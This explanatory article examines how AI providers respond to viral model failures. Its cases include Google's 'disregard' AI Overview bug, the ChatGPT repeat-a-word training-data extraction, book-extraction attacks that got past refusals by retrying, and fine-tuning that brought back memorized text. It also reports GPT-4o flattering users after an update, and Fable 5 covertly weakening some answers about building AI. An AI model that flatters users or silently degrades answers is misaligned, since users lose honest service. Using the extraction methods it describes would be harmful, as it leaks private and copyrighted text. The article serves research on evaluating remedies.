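# Silent patches, bans and refunds: how AI providers respond when a model failure goes viral

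## Viral failures and the ways a provider can respond

A viral failure is misbehavior by a deployed AI product that becomes widely known through posts, press coverage or a published paper. The provider, the company that runs the model or the product, can respond by blocking the prompt, changing the model, suspending the account that showed the failure, or refunding the customer. Providers don't always announce what they did, so outsiders often have to infer it from the product's behavior.

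A small case from May 2026 is typical in most respects. A Google search for the word "disregard" no longer brought up a definition, because Google's AI Overview, the machine-written answer above the ordinary results, treated the word as an instruction. Complaints spread on social media, and technology sites picked them up. By May 22, according to Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026), some searches for the word brought up a grid of news articles about the bug, while others still failed. Google said it was working on a fix. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) reported the same fault with "ignore", "stop" and "remember".

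Providers also learn about flaws that haven't gone viral. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Their report reached the US government, which put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by June 30 the company had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Sometimes a company finds the problem itself, in testing or in usage data. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that such cases are underreported partly because companies have no duty or incentive to publish them.

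A viral failure differs from other failures because thousands of people have the exact prompt and can try it again. The provider therefore has a reason to fix the model's response to that prompt first, whatever it does about other prompts.

### The layers of a deployed product

A chatbot consists of several pieces of software around a model, and a provider can change any of them.

| Layer | What a provider can change | Rough speed | What an outsider sees |
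|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Retrain the model, or restore an earlier version | Weeks to retrain; about a day to restore | Different answers, often to unrelated prompts too |
| System prompt | Reword the standing instructions placed before the user's text | Hours | A new tone or a new refusal; the wording only if it leaks or the provider publishes it |
| Input and output filters | Add a term, move a threshold, train a new classifier | Hours for a term; weeks for a classifier | A refusal, an error, or an answer from another model |
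| Retrieval and tools | Drop a source, stop answering a query, send the request to another model | Hours to days | Changed sources, or no AI answer |
| User interface | Hide, cut off or label an answer | Hours to days | A missing panel, vanished text or a notice |
| Account system | Suspend a user | Minutes | A lockout for one person and no change for anyone else |

Providers have published dates for only a few such changes, so most of these speeds are estimates.

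A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a prompt into text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates them for ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tune a base model on examples of good answers. They then have it write responses, score the responses with reward signals, and adjust the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Each candidate model goes through automated evaluations, hand testing and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year.

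Retraining can also change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

A provider can change the system prompt much faster. OpenAI finished that rollout on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model's behavior was wrong, and reworded the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Outsiders rarely see such rewording, but someone had extracted the prompt before and after the fix, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison. Willison blamed the old system prompt for the flattery, as an OpenAI employee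 had just done in public. Three days later, OpenAI's longer account attributed the flattery to training and mentioned the system prompt only as a quick mitigation.

An input filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Some filters work from a list of forbidden terms. Google's *Vertex AI V1 API* reference, for example, includes a code for blocks that come from a "terminology blocklist". Others are classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller AI systems that detect risky requests or outputs. Google's filters score how likely a text is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Google's developer guide *Safety and content filters* states that filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior", so the model is still just as capable of producing the bad answer if a differently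 worded request gets past them. Some filters also can't be changed quickly. Google says it does not update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released.

In retrieval, a product fetches documents, such as web pages, and passes them to the model along with the question. Google's AI Overviews work this way, and soon after their launch in 2024, one recommended putting glue on pizza. That June, Fortune (2024) reported that Google had quietly cut how often the overviews appeared, from 84% of searches to 15%, according to the marketing firm BrightEdge. Google disputed the figures, saying BrightEdge's set of queries was unrepresentative. The glue answer still appeared sometimes.

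A product may also use several models. In a video that spread in September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four, and repeated the answer through several corrections. It also identified its underlying model as GPT-6. Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that an OpenAI employee had attributed the answers to an older voice model. The employee said the voice model can delegate to a stronger one but had not done so here, which viewers could not have known from the clip.

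The interface determines how much of a provider's response users can see. When a filter moves a request to a less capable Claude model, Anthropic shows a notice and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. Providers can also choose not to show such notices. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, that the model would give weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours and that the company apologized and made the restriction visible.

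A provider can restrict a user's account without changing the product. Unlike search engines, prominent models require an account, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives developers more control over who can study the models.

Many products also involve a deployer, a business that builds its own service on a provider's model or software. According to The Information, when someone got the shopping chatbot on Gap.com to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany, Sierra, the startup whose software powered the bot, apologized to Gap. If the bot behaves better the next day, a shopper can't tell which company intervened.

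### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are short units of text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. One different draw early in an answer can change the rest of it, so the same prompt can fail and then succeed a minute later with no change to the product.

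The same query can produce different answers. When Engadget's staff searched for "disregard" in a private browser window, Google gave the correct definition once and the faulty overview the next time. Sampling may not be the only cause. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and spread its April 2025 rollout over two days, so two people typing the same words can reach different models. Some evidence is also fake. When odd AI Overviews were circulating, Google (2024) complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots". A bad screenshot from Monday and a good one from Thursday are therefore very weak evidence of a fix, and repeated trials on both days would be more reliable.

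Even when a change is real, it is hard to tell which layer of the system produced it. Longpre and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to outside testing. A user may see the same polite refusal whether a moderation filter caught the input, the model declined to answer, or the interface cut off a reply that the model had already written.

Developers who reach a model through its API, the connection meant for other software, get better evidence. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a "refusal" stop code when a classifier intervenes, an error when the input fails a validation check, and ordinary text when the model itself refuses. For Fable 5, however, Anthropic uses the same stop code for classifier blocks and the model's own refusals, and adds a field that names the classifier. Google's *Safety settings* gives separate error codes for safety filters, jailbreak attempts and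 blocklists, though Google's other developer interface also has a catch-all code, "OTHER". Chat users rarely see these codes. Testing through the API does not settle what happened in their chats, since the consumer app may use a different system prompt and different filters.

On the day America.gov launched in September 2026, someone asked its chatbot about widespread fraud in the 2020 US election. It replied that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot of a similar answer. A day later, the same question got the reply "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The Straits Times reported these events in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The journalist Judd Legum concluded in *Watch Trump's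 new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026) that someone had censored the chatbot.

Legum may well be right. The refusal reads like a new instruction or a topic filter, and the chatbot went on contradicting President Trump about inflation, which suggests a narrow rule about elections. But the timing alone isn't enough to establish who changed which setting, or why, and the site's developers had built it with help from two outside models, Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok. It is also debatable whether this was a failure, since the original answer was accurate.

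### Names for the responses

A prompt block is a rule or filter that rejects or suppresses certain inputs, outputs or topics without changing the model. Retraining changes the model's weights and includes fine-tuning on failures that users reported. A rollback returns the product to an earlier version of the model, the system prompt or the surrounding code, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It removes any improvements the update made along with the faults it introduced.

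A silent patch stops a known failure, by any of these methods, without the provider announcing the change when making it. One columnist, whose prompt had crashed several chatbots, wrote that a few of them "seem to have been updated - behind the scenes", in Vumetric's *Big Tech's eventual response to my LLM-crasher bug report was dire* (2024). Such reports are typically tentative because the evidence usually consists of changed behavior and the lack of an announcement. Not every quiet change is a silent patch. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but that update caused a failure rather than fixing one. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 were a policy in place from launch, and the company had disclosed them, though only deep in a long document.

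A suspension takes away a user's access to an account, and a ban does so permanently. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers testing models in good faith have lost accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. A refund returns a customer's money or grants credit instead. Neither a suspension nor a refund repairs the product. The other responses may repair it, or may only stop one exploit (a particular input that triggers the failure) without fixing the vulnerability (the underlying flaw).

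### What public cases leave out

Every catalog of these responses is limited to cases that became public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into an incident database as a funnel. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize AI as the cause, and a record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its scope. The true rates are unknown, but if half of all incidents got through each of these six stages, fewer than two in a hundred would reach the end. The incidents most likely to get through are dramatic, consumer-facing and in English, and incidents that go viral tend to have the same traits.

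Incident counts reflect a good deal about how much attention failures get. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Attention also distorts trends over time. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, while routine use makes each incident less newsworthy and so less likely to be reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says the second effect is probably much larger.

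Records of what companies did afterward are even scarcer. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. Only 48 entries had reports that the editors had tagged as responses. Of those tagged reports, 97% did not meet the database's own definition, which requires an official public response from the developer or deployer. Many recorded the reactions of victims, legislators and other third parties, or remarks that spokespeople made to journalists. Google's statement about "disregard" would count as one of those remarks.

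The responses also bias the public record. A silent patch that works before anyone posts a screenshot leaves nothing to report. A customer who gets a quick refund has little reason to complain in public, and a suspended user may prefer to appeal quietly. Public cases can show what a provider did on a given occasion, and sometimes whether it worked, but counting them cannot show how often providers patch, suspend or refund.

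## Stopping one example and removing its cause

A provider can stop an exploit without fixing the vulnerability behind it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues described a prompt that made ChatGPT recite text from its training data. When they published the result, they warned that blocking the prompt would leave the flaw in place, and used an example from databases to explain why.

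Suppose a website looks up its users by pasting whatever they type into a database command. An attacker can enter a username that contains a second command, such as one that deletes the table of users, and the database will run it. The site's owner could install a firewall that rejects any request containing "drop table", the usual words for deleting a table. That would stop this attack, but attackers could do the same damage in other ways, because the program still treats what users type as part of its instructions. To fix the vulnerability, the owner has to rewrite the program so that it handles user text only as data.

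In the ChatGPT case, the exploit was a request to repeat a word forever. It relied on two vulnerabilities: chat models can depart from their usual behavior, and they memorize parts of their training data. OpenAI could stop the exploit by training the model to refuse the request, or by filtering out prompts that repeat a word many times. The researchers warned that other exploits might look nothing like theirs.

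### The repeat-a-word case

A model has memorized a passage if its weights encode enough of it to reproduce it almost word for word. Every model the team studied had memorized some text. In a standard test, between about 0.2% and 1.4% of the output of nine open models was memorized text. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model they examined, appeared to reproduce almost none. The researchers suspected the cause was alignment, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a polite assistant.

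On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr was working on another paper when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly if a prompt repeated a word several times. On July 31, his team compared some of the output with a public collection of training text, saw long matching passages, and realized that the output contained training data. In early August, several other people noticed the same behavior but didn't realize that the strange text was training data.

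When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it did so a few hundred times and then began producing other text, a change they called divergence. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the web, including a real person's email address and phone number. To distinguish copies from plausible inventions, they merged several public training sets into a nine-terabyte collection and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length after looking for chance overlaps in news articles written later than one of the training sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they set the minimum at twice that length.

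About $200 of queries yielded over 10,000 distinct examples of training data, which ChatGPT emitted about 150 times as often as when behaving normally. The true number of examples was probably higher, since the collection used to check the outputs covered only part of the web. According to Dark Reading's *Simple Hacking Technique Can Extract ChatGPT Training Data*, the team manually searched Google for 494 of the outputs and found exact matches for 150, compared with only 70 in the collection.

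The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, waited the standard 90 days and published on November 28. By then the exploit may have stopped working. Dark Reading tried some of the prompts that week and got no training data, but could not tell whether OpenAI had changed anything. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the publication's questions.

Days later, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT now flagged the request as a violation of its terms of service and content policy. But the warning quoted in Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* was only that the request "may violate our content policy or terms of service." Neowin found no rule in the terms against asking for repetition. The nearest clause prohibited "automated or programmatic" extraction of data outside the API, which hardly describes a person typing one sentence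 into a chat window. OpenAI declined to comment on whether the request broke its rules.

The reporters had therefore seen a warning and no leak. OpenAI told neither Dark Reading nor Neowin what it had changed or when. Providers have reasons to keep quiet about such filters, but the silence makes the order of events hard to establish. Even Breitenbach and Wood (2024), who were well placed to know, give inconsistent accounts in *Bye Bye Bye*, a post on Dropbox's engineering blog. One passage says OpenAI was already filtering repeated words by the time the paper came out, and another says it started afterward. They also report that Dropbox found the filter too narrow, told OpenAI on January 24, 2024, and saw by January 29 that OpenAI had widened it.

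### Why a wider filter leaves the text in the model

Widening the filter took at most five days, but removing the memorized text would have been a far larger job. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. An engineer can't delete a document from a model the way they would delete a record from a database, because training spreads each document's influence across weights that are hard to interpret. The dependable method is to take the document out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is often too expensive for a large model. A provider that learns of a leak in August is therefore unlikely to have removed the text by November, and a filter is a sensible interim measure.

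Remedies that leave the model unchanged, such as Google's removal of AI summaries from some health searches, suppress a failure without removing its cause.

A provider could in principle filter the answers instead of the prompts, comparing everything the model writes with its training data and blocking any copy, however the user obtained it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built such a filter a year before the ChatGPT case. It blocked every exact copy, but users could still get the memorized material in a slightly altered form by making small changes to the style they asked for, and sometimes by using the original prompt unchanged. A looser match would catch more near-copies, but it would presumably also block more legitimate quotations and stock phrases.

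Another option is to repair the divergence inside the model. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a mechanism that appears to help models write fluently, in which the first token of a text gets far more than its share of weight. In LLaMA-2, the open model they studied most closely, an early layer identifies the first token as the one with no other token to draw on. A long run of one word produces nearly the same result in that layer as the word standing alone, so the model treats the repeated words as first tokens too, and its output diverges.

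Yona and colleagues write that detecting repetition alone would not address this problem, since they caused the same internal disturbance with inputs that repeat no word. Their remedy changes the model by holding a neuron at its ordinary value for every token after the first. In their examples, the patched model kept repeating the word as asked. They also ran five standard benchmarks on three open models to check for other damage. LLaMA-2's scores changed by less than one point, and the largest fall in any model was 1.83 points.

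This is much closer to a fix than a filter is. But the team did not measure how often the inputs without repetition led to leaks, and they acknowledge that the patch does not fully remove the weakness, which is inherent in this type of network. Even a patch that completely prevented divergence would leave the memorized text in the weights, where a different kind of exploit could still extract it.

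### Leaks from later models

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2025) describes two attacks that undid the alignment of commercial models, including ChatGPT, and recovered thousands of training examples.

Later work has recovered much longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get four commercial models to recite whole books, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards to extract text from the Claude and GPT models, but not from Gemini or Grok. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books, however, recovered 10% or less, and the settings differed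 between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. The procedure failed on a control, a novel published after all four models' training data ended.

GPT-4.1's low score is partly due to refusals. It reproduced most of the first chapter and then refused to continue. The researchers recovered more of the text by restarting from each later chapter and retrying after refusals. The model sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model has not memorized something.

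The team notified the four providers on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. On November 29 the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in the Claude app, but providers retire old models routinely, so its removal may have been unrelated to the report. On December 9 the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

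In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose, a task that a company selling a writing assistant might choose. Given only plot summaries, the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made the models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little, which suggests that the books were already in the weights and that training on familiar prose made them accessible again.

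The most direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its weights from both before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. The original model reproduced as much as 92.0% of a test book. Assistant training cut the share to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami's novels raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Assistant training had therefore not erased the books, since fine-tuning on another author's novels could not have brought them back.

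The percentages need careful reading because Liu and colleagues count any matching run of five or more words and pool 100 attempts for each excerpt. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words. Such short matches can be misleading. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model OLMo 2 correctly completed ten-token endings from Wikipedia articles it had never seen about 24% as often as endings from its training data. It must have predicted the unseen endings, since it could not have memorized them. However, Liu and colleagues ran controls that put chance matches well below their results, and some of their matches are far too long to be coincidence. With GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of the novel *Coraline*.

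All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them, so we can't tell from these results how much the newest models would leak. But the results show that two years after the repeat-a-word case, major providers were still relying on alignment and filters to hide text their models had memorized.

### A four-part test of a remedy

To find out what a remedy achieved, testers have to try more than the input that went viral. A useful test measures four things before and after the change. The numbers in this table are invented.

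| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the reported wording | 90% | 0% |
| Failure rate on paraphrases | 80% | 60% |
| Failure rate on different inputs with the same cause | 30% | 30% |
| Wrongful refusals of harmless inputs | 0% | 12% |

The famous prompt no longer works, but the other rows suggest that the provider blocked it without removing the cause. The block catches the reported wording and some close variants, but not inputs that reach the flaw by another route, and it now rejects about one harmless request in eight. Removing the cause would also have lowered the figure in the third row. A user who tries only the famous prompt may still conclude that the provider has fixed the problem.

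A single average would hide most of this. If a tester ran equal numbers of the three kinds of failing input, the overall failure rate would drop from about 67% to 30%. The provider could truthfully announce that it had cut failures by more than half, even though the vulnerability had not changed.

Sampling makes answers vary, so each percentage also needs to come from many trials. A prompt that fails in none of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. The drop on paraphrases from 80% to 60% would be fairly convincing with 100 trials before and 100 after, but with 20 before and 20 after it could easily be luck. Testers should also keep some paraphrases private, since a provider can train on or block any wording it has seen.

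The third row is the hardest to measure because the tester needs a theory of the cause, and testers with different theories could reach opposite verdicts on the same remedy. If the cause in the ChatGPT case was divergence, the tester should try other prompts that derail the model, and the neuron patch might do well. If the cause was memorization, the tester should try anything that might bring out the stored text, including fine-tuning, and the same patch might achieve nothing.

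Without the fourth row, a provider could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, observe the same problem in research on making models forget, where many benchmarks reward a model simply for not giving the old answer, so a blanket refusal can score very well. They also report that paraphrases or questions in another language often recover supposedly forgotten content. The harmless inputs should resemble the exploit, such as a request to write a word 50 times to fill space in a page layout. If the tester drew them from all of ChatGPT's traffic, almost none would involve repetition, and the effect on harmless requests would look negligible.

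The public evidence on OpenAI's filter covers little of this table. Reporters tried the reported wording and saw no leak, and Dropbox showed that some different inputs still worked until late January. Neither published failure rates or counted the harmless requests that the filter blocked. Anthropic's account of its Fable 5 filter addresses the first and fourth rows, but gives no figure for wrongful refusals.

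### When every known exploit is blocked

If a provider gets the first three rows down to zero, no input anyone has tried produces the memorized text, and it is not obvious that a flaw remains. Nobody can test inputs that nobody has thought of, and text the model never outputs can't embarrass anyone. Ahmed and colleagues note that perfect safeguards may be infeasible, in which case prevention may mean making reasonable best efforts. A provider that has blocked every known exploit has arguably made such efforts.

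Some of the evidence favors this view. Cooper and colleagues estimated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would continue a passage from a book word for word. They compared this with a baseline from a comparable document that was not in the training data, and counted a passage as memorized if its probability was higher than the baseline could explain. For 50-token passages, the threshold was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would turn up about once in a billion trillion attempts. So there can be good statistical evidence that a model has memorized a passage even if nobody will ever extract it by sampling. Cooper and colleagues would reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that a model is almost certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts.

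Those probabilities, however, hold for one set of weights and one way of prompting. A customer can change the weights by fine-tuning the model, which in Liu and colleagues' experiments brought back whole passages that the assistant version had withheld. Filters protect only the products in which the provider runs them. The flaw therefore remains, because the text is still in the model and a new prompt, further training or a missing filter could bring it out. This is less serious for a chatbot that only its provider can modify than for a model whose weights anyone can download.

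Yoon and colleagues propose that a model has unlearned some data only if it is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. This standard does not depend on a list of known exploits. A filter doesn't meet it, however many prompts it catches, because the model behind the filter is unchanged. Applying the standard requires training the second model or finding a convincing substitute, which few providers would do after a viral post.

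Researchers can sometimes look inside a model instead. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) describes a test of 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. With most of the methods, the researchers could restore much of the supposedly forgotten information from the networks' inner layers, which tests of the outputs alone would have missed. Image classifiers are far simpler than chatbots, so the result is at most weak evidence about a product like ChatGPT.

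Even retraining may not prevent the output that people complained about. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a company that deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and trains a new image model. The model might still draw something very like him, because it can generalize from other material. Retraining without the pictures resolves a complaint about their use, but the company may still need a filter if the complaint was about what the model draws.

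The law may also treat stored text as a problem in itself. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling against OpenAI, under appeal when they wrote, which found that a work memorized in a model's weights can be an infringing copy even apart from any output. Liu and colleagues cite an English judgment that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store its training data. A filter that stops every known exploit might satisfy a person whose phone number ChatGPT recited, as long as it keeps working, but it would not remove the copy alleged by a publisher relying on the German ruling.

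## Blocking prompts, names and features

A provider can put up a block within hours because it doesn't have to change the model, only describe the requests or answers it wants to stop. Most problems with blocks come from that description. A description that is too narrow lets rewordings through (under-blocking), one that is too broad also stops harmless requests (over-blocking), and many blocks do both.

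### How a block recognizes a request

The narrowest kind is an exact match. The software acts only if the whole query is on a list, usually ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. If the list contains "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", "normal liver blood test range" still gets through. Exact matching rarely stops a harmless request, because a person has approved every entry, but it misses any wording that nobody has thought of.

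A keyword filter looks for a word or phrase anywhere in the text. The keyword "liver" would catch both of those queries, but it would also catch recipes for liver and onions. Engineers can narrow the rule by requiring "liver" and "range" together, but neither rule catches "is my ALT too high", which uses the abbreviation for a liver enzyme. Keyword filters also miss misspellings and queries in other languages.

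A classifier learns from many examples, so it can recognize wordings that nobody put on a list. Lowering the score at which it blocks a text stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

When few people trigger a failure, even an excellent classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a hypothetical product receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. It will block 99 harmful requests a day and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

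A provider can also switch off a feature, or restrict it so tightly that the failure can't easily occur. It might stop showing AI answers on a whole topic, or end every chat after a few turns. The provider then doesn't have to predict which wordings will trigger the failure, but users lose the harmless uses of the feature, and the same model may still be available through another product.

Outsiders can sometimes tell which kind of block they have hit by making small changes to the request. If changing one letter gets the request answered, the software is probably matching text, because a good classifier would score both versions nearly the same.

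### Google's liver-test summaries

In early January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading medical information. One example was the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, the Overview did not adequately consider context or the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that seriously ill people could think their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments.

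On Sunday, January 11, the Guardian reported that the Overview had disappeared for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Its reporters still got AI summaries when they typed "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range", where "lft" is short for liver function test. Google said it was reviewing those examples. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) pointed out that Google had removed summaries only for the flagged phrases, not for health searches in general. An exact-match rule would produce the results of these four searches, but so would a narrow keyword rule.

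Several hours after the Guardian's article came out, TechCrunch tried the reworded queries and found that none of them still produced an Overview, TechBriefly (2026) reported. The two original queries still had none on Tuesday morning, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

Google may have written a broader rule in those few hours, or it may have added two more phrases to a list. TechCrunch's check can't distinguish between these, because the Guardian had just printed the rewordings and Google had seen them. A tester would have needed wordings that nobody had published. Google may also have changed nothing, and the summaries may have failed to appear by chance, though that becomes less likely with each query that returned no summary.

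Google would not explain the removals, and did not say that the liver answers were wrong or that it had taken them down because of the Guardian. "We do not comment on individual removals within Search," a spokesperson told The Independent, adding that the company makes "broad improvements" when Overviews miss some context, and acts under its policies where appropriate. The spokesperson also said that Google's clinicians had reviewed the reported answers and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it.

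The clinicians and the critics could both be right, because a list of ranges can be correct and match a reputable website, yet still reassure someone who needs a doctor. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, objected mainly to what the answers left out. A liver function test is a set of different blood tests, and the numbers in an Overview might not be the right ones for the patient's test. The Overviews also failed to warn that people with serious liver disease can get normal results.

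Later evidence suggests that omissions of this kind are common. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions between September 16 and 18, 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set that includes physicians' criteria for what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid. A language model graded the Overviews against those criteria. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even on accuracy, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points, and stated errors for the rest.

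The study also gives reasons to doubt the kind of review that Google described. Among Overviews that had passed a general check for factual errors, 28% still contained an inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had specifically said to avoid for that question. Agreement with a website was also a poor guide to quality. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements with citations, but Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete than the others.

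Google removed only a very small part of this in January. According to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, summaries about cancer and mental health that the Guardian had also criticized stayed up. In September, Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues asked. The figures show that Google hadn't decided to keep AI summaries away from health questions, but they can't show whether its broad improvements made the answers better, because nobody ran the same questions before January.

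The block took very little away from users. People who typed the two questions got short excerpts from ordinary search results, and TechBriefly reports that they could still open AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for the same queries. Neither alternative is obviously safer than an Overview. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared Overviews with featured snippets, the web page extracts that Google displays prominently in its results, on 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases, and the snippets linked to commercial sources more often. Removing an Overview may just lead readers to another short answer with its own faults.

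Nobody outside Google knows how many people had relied on the liver summaries. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that this is true of AI health advice in general, because harm leaves no record outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it and independent researchers can't measure it. Google's block covered the queries a newspaper had tried, and a similar answer that no journalist had seen would probably have stayed up.

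### Glue on pizza

The sequence in January 2026 resembled one from the launch of AI Overviews in May 2024, when Google's advice to put glue on pizza, which came from an old Reddit joke, went viral. Within days, 9to5Google found that Google had stopped showing an Overview for "cheese not sticking to pizza", the query that had produced the advice. The site also found no Overview when it searched for what temperature to cook chicken at. Google said it was "taking swift action where appropriate under our content policies" and using the examples to develop broader improvements.

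Soon afterward, Google described those improvements in *AI Overviews*, a post on its blog. Google wrote that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one", and listed changes that went well beyond the viral searches. It had built better detection of nonsensical questions, reduced the use of satire, limited material from users where it could mislead, and restricted Overviews on queries where they weren't proving helpful. In the same post, Google acknowledged that it also removes individual responses that break its policies. So Google was using both methods in 2024, and the quoted statement is accurate only if "simply" means "only".

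In June, a developer named Colin McMillen searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got the advice again, in an Overview that drew on news articles about the original mistake. The Verge reproduced the result, but when 9to5Google tried that query and similar ones a day later, no Overview appeared. Roytburg (2024) reported in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* that Fortune's journalists also got no Overview from searches involving pizza, cheese and glue.

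The second failure had the same cause as the first. Google's system was still retrieving pages that mentioned glue and pizza together without detecting that they described a joke or an error. Press coverage had created more such pages.

The broader changes may have helped, but some of the underlying weakness seems to remain. In July 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, found that Google's AI answers gave forum and social media posts the same authority as medical institutions. It is also unclear how much users lost from the 2024 blocks. A cook who got ordinary search results for a question about cheese lost almost nothing. But if Google cut Overviews as sharply as BrightEdge's disputed figures suggest, many people lost useful answers because of a few absurd ones.

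### Google Photos and the gorilla label

Google used a block much earlier in its Photos app, which sorts pictures by what they show. In June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, posted that the app had labeled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologized and stopped applying the label. An executive promised longer-term work on the image recognition itself, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

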